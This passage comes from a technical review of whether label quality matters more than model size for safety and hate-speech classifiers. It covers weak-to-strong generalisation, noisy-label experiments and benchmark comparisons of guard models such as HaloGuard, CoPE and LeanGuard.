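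*More Than a Model* (2025) argues more directly that labels matter more than the type of model. It reports on five classifiers trained on HateXplain, the set of hate-speech posts with three raters each. The classifiers range from logistic regression on word counts to ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. One version of the data contains only posts on which all three raters agreed, and the other contains every post with a majority label.

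In classifying posts as hate speech, offensive or normal, ALBERT had an F1 of 0.817 with unanimous posts and 0.689 with majority labels. The best of the simpler methods based on word counts scored 0.773 and about 0.65. ALBERT's lead was about 0.04 in both versions of the data, much smaller than the difference of about 0.12 between the versions.

But the test posts changed along with the training posts, and a test set without contested posts is easier regardless of how the model was trained. We can estimate how much easier from Muhumuza and colleagues' BERT, which was trained on majority labels from the same dataset. It was about 69% accurate overall and 58% accurate on contested posts. Slightly more than half of the posts with a majority label are unanimous, so it must have been about 80% accurate on those. That is close to the 0.817 ALBERT scored after training only on unanimous posts. The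 measures aren't identical, but most of the drop seems to come from the harder test and little of it from noisier training labels. The researchers checked that dataset size didn't explain the drop, but this doesn't address the change in the test.

A preprint from August 2026 has the same weakness in a more serious form. It covers 135 conditions, combining five text datasets, three models and nine degrees of cleaning. On Yelp reviews with one to five stars, RoBERTa led a simple linear classifier by almost nine points of macro F1 before any cleaning. Deleting every review with a suspicious label raised the linear classifier's score from 0.54 to 0.80 and RoBERTa's from 0.63 to 0.75. But a linear classifier of the same type had picked out the suspicious reviews, and they were deleted before the split into training and test folds, so the test no longer contained most of the reviews that were hard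 for the linear model. The result is therefore not good evidence that a simple model with clean labels beats a larger one.

Outside safety, *Fault Lines* (2025) finds that transformers, the family that includes BERT, seem to withstand biased label errors better than boosting models, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The advantage depends on tuning, and the transformers' results vary more.

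### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The most systematic evidence on model size comes from experiments in which a small model supplies the bad labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used weak models supervising strong ones as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels.

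They summarise each result as the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on the small model's labels, "supervisor" is the accuracy of the small model, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is at 70% and the ceiling is at 90%, a student that reaches 80% has recovered half of the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that just copies its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

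"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" trained larger student models on labels produced by smaller supervisor models, all from the GPT-4 family. The largest model took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. On 22 text-classification datasets covering subjects such as ethics and sentiment, students almost always did better than their supervisors. Even with the weakest supervisors, students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap between the supervisor and the same student model trained on correct labels, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On these tasks, a larger model made up for a substantial part of the label errors.

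The results were much worse on reward modelling, the task most like safety labelling. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, and OpenAI trained one on a private set of human preferences. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. In the example above, a student with a PGR of 10% would improve from 70% to 72%, whereas correct labels would have taken it to 90%. On chess puzzles, PGR fell as the student model got larger.

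### Letting the student overrule its labels

Burns and colleagues got their best results on the text datasets by rewarding the student for trusting its own predictions. Let s be the student's probability that an item is harmful and w the label it receives. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) writes this auxiliary confidence loss as

L = (1 − γ) × CE(s, w) + γ × CE(s, ŝ)

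where CE is the cross-entropy and ŝ is the student's own decision. In the notation of *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), ŝ is 1 if s is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The weight γ starts at zero and grows during training, so the student first learns the task from the labels and then relies more on itself.

This has the same effect as training on the blended label (1 − γ)w + γŝ. For example, raters label the coded insults "harmful" only 40% of the time. Suppose t and γ are both 0.5. If the student already scores the insults above 0.5, the blended label averages 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, and the student keeps flagging them. Any γ above one sixth keeps this average above 0.5. But if the student scores them below 0.5, the blended label averages only 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2, and training makes the student more certain of the raters' mistaken judgment that the insults are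 harmless.

This loss is one way to keep a model's scores partly based on its pretraining, which is necessary, according to the theory, to overcome errors that most raters make. It works only if the model recognises coded insults before γ grows and still recognises them after the first phase of training on the raters' labels.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the text datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. This fits the idea that the extra accuracy comes from what the large model had already learned. The researchers found no method that worked in every setting and called their methods proofs of concept.

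*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a later test on data closer to safety classification. It used GPT-2 models of different sizes and CAI-Harmless, a dataset about the harmlessness of chatbot answers, and the confidence loss helped only slightly. Even the largest GPT-2 is far less capable than GPT-4, so the small gain may be due to the weaker student models as much as to the data.

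The same paper found that reversing the roles of label and prediction in the cross-entropy consistently helped. With two classes, the reversed loss pushes the score with strength log(w/(1 − w)), where w is the label. A label of 0.9 pushes with strength 2.2, while a label of 0.5 doesn't push at all, so cases where the supervisor is undecided have no effect on the student. This is useful when an unreliable labeller is less confident on the cases it gets wrong, but it doesn't correct confident mistakes.

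### How far students copy their supervisors' errors

Burns and colleagues found that when the supervisor was wrong, larger students agreed with it less often than smaller ones did, although all of them had trained to imitate it. The confidence loss reduced this agreement further. If large models simply used their capacity to memorise bad labels, the larger students should have copied more of the supervisor's errors.

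The students did copy some errors, though, and copied more as training went on. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before it had seen all the training data once. The student was learning the supervisor's systematic errors, and this can't be ordinary memorisation because it had not yet seen any example twice. With unlimited data, ordinary training should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero, as the theory section also concluded.

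Using correct labels instead of the supervisor's to decide when to stop training raised PGR by about 10 percentage points on the text datasets. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the gain was about 15 points with ordinary training and 5 with the confidence loss. Burns and colleagues regard this as cheating, because nobody would have correct labels for tasks beyond human ability. But a team building a safety classifier can pay experts to label a few hundred held-out examples and use them to decide when to stop, as long as it keeps them separate from the test set.

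It is less certain that the rest carries over to human labels. A small model makes mistakes because it can't do the task, and its mistakes may look haphazard to a larger model. People often make simple, consistent mistakes, such as flagging every conversation in which the user is hostile. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behaviour well, which would make human errors easier to imitate than a weak model's. Their early experiments with artificial errors also suggest that students recover more of the performance gap when the errors are hard to copy. The low PGR on human preferences doesn't settle the question, because the student's labels in that experiment still came from a small model.

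### Image models with half their labels wrong

Size can also mean the amount of data, and one result from image classification seems to show that label quality hardly matters when there is enough data. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained a network with 86 million parameters on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet. It reached 73.8% accuracy with correct labels. With half of the labels replaced at random, it reached 71.1% in the same training time and 74.8% in twice the time. On a subset with 100 classes, the same network's accuracy fell from 64.5% to 45.9% even with the extra training.

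Peng and Jin attribute the difference to the total amount of correct information in the data. The number of classes must also matter, for the reason given in the theory section. Here the right label is still about a thousand times as common as any particular wrong one, whereas flipping half the labels in a two-class safety dataset at random would leave no information in them.

The errors may also have been unusually harmless because, according to the paper, they were introduced dynamically. If that means new errors were drawn each time a photograph was used in training, each photograph had its correct label in about 300 of the 600 passes of the longer training. A rater's mistake, however, stays in the dataset, so the network trains on the same wrong label in every pass.

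Peng and Jin also tried systematic errors, on smaller datasets and with a smaller network. They always changed labels to the next class in the list, so each class had only one possible wrong label. On a ten-class dataset with a third of the labels wrong, accuracy was 88.0%, close to the 89.2% with random errors. With half of them wrong, so that the wrong label was as common as the right one, accuracy was 40.7%, compared with 85.4% with random errors.

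## Small guard models trained on more consistent labels

Several recent guard models match or beat models many times their size, and their developers mostly credit the training data. It is hard to tell how much consistent labels contributed, because a new guard model usually differs from the models it is compared with in much more than its labels. The published scores also often come from the model's own developers. If consistent labels do explain the results, a team with a fixed budget should spend less on model size and more on labels.

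### Labels that come before the text

HaloGuard's developers choose a label first and then have a language model write a prompt to fit it, rather than collecting prompts and asking raters to label them. Their written policy, described in *HaloGuard 1.0*, has 46 parts and 2,940 subcategories. One harmful subcategory covers choosing an accelerant for arson. Beside it, the developers list the legitimate topics that people most easily confuse with it, such as analyzing a fire-investigation report.

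The language model then writes a harmful prompt and a harmless one together. The two share a topic and much of their vocabulary but differ in what the user wants. A classifier that flags every mention of accelerants gets one prompt in each pair wrong, so it has to learn to recognise intent. The finished dataset has about 1.26 million prompts, 35% of them harmful.

This procedure rules out slips by tired raters, but the language models make their own mistakes. A supposedly harmless counterpart can contain real instructions. In another case, a model asked to translate a prompt replied with a refusal in Swahili, and the refusal entered the data labeled "harmless". The developers use another model to check records against the policy and rewrite those that no longer match their labels. They don't report how many labels in the finished dataset a careful person would dispute, so its noise rate is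 unknown.

A classifier can also learn the wrong rule from correct labels. In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as dangerous, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Translating the matching harmless prompts as well reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In the developers' multilingual tests, the model with 0.8 billion parameters (0.8B) flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.1% in English. The 4B version still flagged 60.7% of the Indic prompts and 52.6% of the Southeast Asian ones.

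The developers blame a shortage of harmful examples in those languages, but their counts don't support this. Harmful prompts make up an even smaller share of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, yet the 0.8B model flags only 22.5% of harmless prompts there.

### Where HaloGuard's lead comes from

The developers compared HaloGuard with other open guard models on seven English benchmarks. The table shows the average F1 and the scores on four of the seven, all as percentages.

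| Guard model | Parameters | Average of seven | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | WildGuardTest | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard | 0.8B | 90.9 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 95.9 | 86.7 |
| HaloGuard | 4B | 92.1 | 87.4 | 84.5 | 96.2 | 88.0 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7B | 87.0 | 74.1 | 71.5 | 88.1 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 84.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 87.7 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 86.2 | 68.8 | 68.9 | 88.9 | 91.4 |
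| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 75.9 | 73.5 | 51.3 | 73.0 | 67.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 27B | 70.0 | 80.5 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 69.0 |

Size adds little within a model family. With five times as many parameters, HaloGuard scores 1.2 points higher, and with thirteen times as many, Qwen3Guard scores 1.5 points higher. The two families' smallest models are close in size and both start from Alibaba's Qwen models, yet HaloGuard's scores 6.2 points higher. Something in HaloGuard's recipe matters more than size on these benchmarks, though its base model is also a newer version of Qwen.

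HaloGuard's 3.9-point lead over PolyGuard-Qwen comes from OpenAI Moderation, ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. It trails by 3.6 points on Aegis, and the two models are within two points of each other on the other three benchmarks. HaloGuard's developers used the published training prompts of ToxicChat and WildGuard as style references and as hard examples, so the test prompts may have resembled its training data. That can't fully explain the lead, because the developers did the same with Aegis, where HaloGuard is behind, and their list of sources doesn't include OpenAI Moderation, where it leads by nearly ten points.

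The comparison also depends on the benchmark. On PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual benchmark built by PolyGuard's developers, HaloGuard's 0.8B model scored 86.1 and PolyGuard-Qwen scored 87.1. HaloGuard's policy covers only requests for something harmful, so a bare insult gets a score near zero, and its developers therefore left out a benchmark of toxic language. They also attributed about half of the apparent failures they reviewed to benchmark errors.

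### One post under contradictory policies

CoPE, a 9B model from the company Zentropi, takes a written policy and a post as input and outputs 1 or 0 for whether the policy covers the post. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe how they produced its labels, a method they call binocular labelling:

1. They write a policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
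2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels the same posts under both versions.
3. Where the two labels match, they accept them. Where they differ, a person reads the post and picks the label that is more faithful to the policy.
4. They clarify the policy wherever the mismatches revealed a vague passage, and start again. They stop when the two sets of labels match with an F1 above 0.9.

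People therefore see only a small share of the posts, mostly those where the policy's wording makes a difference. As with the unanimous labels in GuardZoo, nobody checks a post that GPT-4 mislabels under both wordings. Chakrabarti and colleagues want policies that independent readers would apply the same way, but this procedure mainly measures whether a single tool labels posts consistently.

They then wrote stricter and more lenient versions of each policy, about 15 to 25 per subject in some areas, and labelled the same posts under each. They call this contradictory example training. If a post breaks three of five policies, a model that gives the same answer regardless of the policy is right at most 60% of the time, so training rewards the model for using the policy's text.

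Ordinary classifiers can't use merged datasets that were labeled under different policies. Similar posts in the merged data have opposite labels, and a classifier that receives only the posts has to treat the conflict as noise. If the classifier also receives the policy, both labels can be correct.

The table shows F1 as a percentage. The researchers made every test set except Ethos themselves.

| Test | CoPE, 9B | GPT-4o | ShieldGemma, 9B | Llama Guard 3, 8B |
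|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 80 | 74 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 85 | 60 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 78 | 73 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 52 | – |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84 | 84 | 82 | 83 |

The developers assume GPT-4o is about 100 times larger than CoPE. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results don't show how CoPE compares with today's frontier models. On harassment, GPT-4o was right every time it flagged a post but caught only 17% of the violations, which looks more like a narrower reading of the policy than a lack of ability.

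ShieldGemma is a more useful comparison because it is the same size as CoPE and is also built on a Google Gemma 2 model. CoPE leads it by between 4 and 21 points on tests from CoPE's developers, which were labelled by the same procedure as CoPE's training data. On Ethos, which other researchers labelled, the lead is two points. Much of CoPE's advantage may therefore come from learning to label as SafetyKit and the people who corrected it do. Even so, CoPE can apply a changed policy without retraining much better than ShieldGemma can, which is valuable.

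### The same corpus with and without reasoning

HaloGuard and CoPE both changed the data and the training method together. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) kept the data fixed. It uses the 127,465 training examples of GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Each example has both labels and a written chain of reasoning, so Na could train the same model with and without the reasoning.

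The scores below average F1 over three tasks: recognising harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals. Each is the mean of three runs.

| Base model | Trained on reasoning and labels | Trained on labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1.24B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5, 220M | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT, 395M | – | 82.90 |

The reasoning made no difference to Llama and hurt T5. When Na regenerated GuardReasoner's reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only 5% of inputs, so the verdict mostly seems to be fixed before the reasoning is generated. The best result came from ModernBERT, an encoder that gives its verdict in a single step. Na released this version as LeanGuard, which scored slightly higher than the published 1B- and 3B-parameter GuardReasoner models (82.05 and 82.50) and used about a hundredth of the 1B model's compute.

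Noise-resistant training didn't help either. Label smoothing left LeanGuard's score unchanged at 82.88, and generalised cross-entropy lowered it to 81.83. Longer training raised it to 83.37.

Na also flipped some of the training labels at random without changing the texts. By the rule from the theory section, n labels with uniform noise at rate r are equivalent to about n(1 − 2r)² clean ones, which gives the second column of the table. The original labels surely contain some errors, so "clean" here only means unflipped.

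| Labels flipped | Equivalent number of unflipped labels | LeanGuard | T5, 220M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 127,000 | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82,000 | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 46,000 | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 20,000 | 80.56 | 75.43 |

In a separate experiment, LeanGuard scored 81.43 after training on a quarter of the corpus, about 32,000 examples, with no labels flipped. That falls between its scores with 20% and 30% of labels flipped, as expected from the rule. The match may be partly luck, since the LeanGuard scores in the table come from a single run, but it is consistent with the idea that uniform noise mainly reduces the amount of useful data.

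Changing the model more than made up for this kind of noise. LeanGuard trained on data with 30% of the labels flipped beat T5 trained with none flipped. The two models differ in size, design and the age of their pretraining, so the advantage isn't due to size alone. The experiment includes only random flips, not misreadings that raters share.

### A category that failed at every size

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3, an 8B-parameter guard model, to label about 97,000 public prompts as safe or as one of seven categories of harm. They then trained six much smaller classifiers on those labels and tested them on 6,361 prompts with labels from other sources.

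On adversarial prompts, a 66M-parameter encoder had an average F1 of 0.618, compared with 0.588 for its teacher. On a balanced set from the industry benchmark AILuminate, the teacher scored higher, with 0.556 compared with the encoder's 0.500. A small model can apparently learn to reproduce most of a consistent labeller's judgements, including the mistaken ones.

Cruz Filho and colleagues removed parts of the recipe one at a time from a 4M network to see which mattered. Only rebalancing rare categories made a clear difference. Without it, F1 fell from 0.422 to 0.251 on the balanced set and from 0.573 to 0.196 on self-harm. Correcting the teacher's known errors appeared to lower F1 slightly, from 0.443 to 0.422. The drop is probably due to chance, since each result comes from one run and the same type of network scored 0.451 in the study's main comparison.

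This is weak evidence that label quality is unimportant, because the corrections affected fewer than 3% of the training prompts and mostly concerned a single source of personal data.

Rebalancing may also work mostly by moving the cut-off. The method multiplies the weight of each example in a category by the square root of the ratio of examples outside the category to examples inside it, up to a limit of 12. Only about 1,300 prompts concern self-harm, so each counts nearly nine times. With unlimited data, that would have the same effect as lowering the cut-off for self-harm from 0.5 to about 0.10. The researchers kept every cut-off at 0.5 and didn't try the simpler remedy of lowering them.

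Models of every size did poorly on one category, "harmful advice", with an F1 of about 0.20 on the full benchmark for both the 4M network and the 8B teacher. The researchers conclude that they defined the category badly. They had started from AILuminate's category of specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice, and widened it to cover any harm that takes the form of advice. Models usually marked such prompts safe or assigned them to the category for the crime the advice was about.

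The conclusion is probably right, but the agreement across sizes supports it less than it seems to. All the small models learned from the same teacher, which used its own categories, and the researchers then mapped those onto theirs. The training labels therefore contained little or nothing of the wider definition, so a larger model couldn't recover it from them. On the AILuminate prompts, where the narrower definition applies, F1 was higher, between 0.29 and 0.42 for the five models with published scores. The three language models scored about 0.41 whether they had 0.5B or 8B parameters, and the two encoders scored about 0.30.

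### Size and detection across 14 guards

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open models with 110M to 20B parameters on 79,331 texts. It found almost no correlation between recall and the logarithm of model size (r = 0.21, p = 0.48). A 4B version of Qwen3Guard caught 84% of the harmful texts, while the 12B Llama Guard 4 caught 33% and OpenAI's 20B gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25%.

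Recall by itself depends heavily on how readily a model flags content as harmful. Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", which Harsh and colleagues counted as harmful. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard's recall would have been 47% and its rank would have dropped from first to tenth.

The paper also gives each model's Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes false alarms into account. Across all 14 models, this coefficient has a correlation of about 0.67 with model size, but that is due to three small encoders, two of which specialise in politeness and hate speech. Among the 11 guards based on larger language models, the correlation is slightly negative, at about −0.24. Size doesn't seem to predict quality within that group, although comparing 11 models with different training data can't isolate the effect of size.

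The test labels suit some policies better than others. About 85% of the texts, including every safe one, come from RealToxicityPrompts, where an automatic toxicity score above 0.5 counts as harmful. Llama Guard 4 caught over 90% of the harmful requests in two other sources but only 22% of the toxic texts from RealToxicityPrompts, probably because its policy tolerates rude language. HaloGuard wasn't among the 14 tested, but it would presumably do badly for the same reason.

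### Models that read the policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models, with 20B and 120B parameters, that read a developer's policy each time they judge a text and reason about how it applies. They need no labels from the developer. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives the two models nearly identical scores on two public benchmarks. Both had an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI Moderation, and on ToxicChat the 20B model scored 79.9% and the 120B model 79.3%. Before its safety training, the 20B model scored about four points lower on each benchmark, so the training made more difference to the scores than a sixfold increase in parameters.

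OpenAI also reports that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better, especially on complex risks. HaloGuard's results are consistent with this: its 0.8B model scored 83.7% and 83.5% on the same two benchmarks. However, its developers ran the tests themselves and had used ToxicChat's training prompts. OpenAI's statement concerns classifiers trained on many high-quality labels, so it doesn't show whether fewer or worse labels would have been enough.

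A model that reads the policy avoids the raters' mistakes, but it can misread the policy. On an internal OpenAI test with several policies, the 120B model was right 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

### The missing comparison

It is hard to say how much of HaloGuard's or CoPE's success is due to the labels, because the models also differ from others in many other ways. HaloGuard has a newer base model than most of its rivals and about 1.2 million training prompts. The number of examples matters by itself. LeanGuard gained about 1.5 points when it was trained on its whole corpus instead of a quarter of it, as much as Qwen3Guard gained from having thirteen times as many parameters.

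HaloGuard's prompts are also synthetic and come in pairs. The harmless prompts in these pairs might improve a classifier even if some labels were wrong, because they cover borderline cases that other datasets lack. Both HaloGuard and CoPE do best on tests whose labels follow a policy close to the one each model learned.

To isolate label quality, a team would change only the labels and keep the texts, policy, base model and training settings fixed. One version of the data would have a single crowd rater's label for each text, and a second would have labels from experts who applied the same policy. A third would use the expert labels but flip some at random, as many in each class as the crowd got wrong.

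The team would train a small and a large model on each version several times and test them all on labels from other experts. Comparing results from the first two versions would show how much better labels help. Comparing results from the first and third would show how much of the damage comes from the pattern of the errors rather than their number.

None of these reports contains that experiment. Na changed the labels on fixed texts, but only at random. Cruz Filho and colleagues tested with and without their corrections, but made few of them. Google's ad-safety experiment used expert labels and two sizes of model, but changed the ads along with the labels. The audit of Civil Comments and BeaverTails kept the texts and the model fixed, but an algorithm made the corrections, and many of the ones people checked were wrong.

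HaloGuard's developers could run much of it cheaply, since they already have the prompts, a detailed policy and two sizes of model. One crowd vote on each of 30,000 prompts would cost $450 at the 1.5 cents per judgement that Jigsaw paid. The labels from the policy could serve as the clean set once experts had checked a sample. Synthetic prompts may be easier to label, though, so the crowd would probably make fewer mistakes than it does on real traffic.
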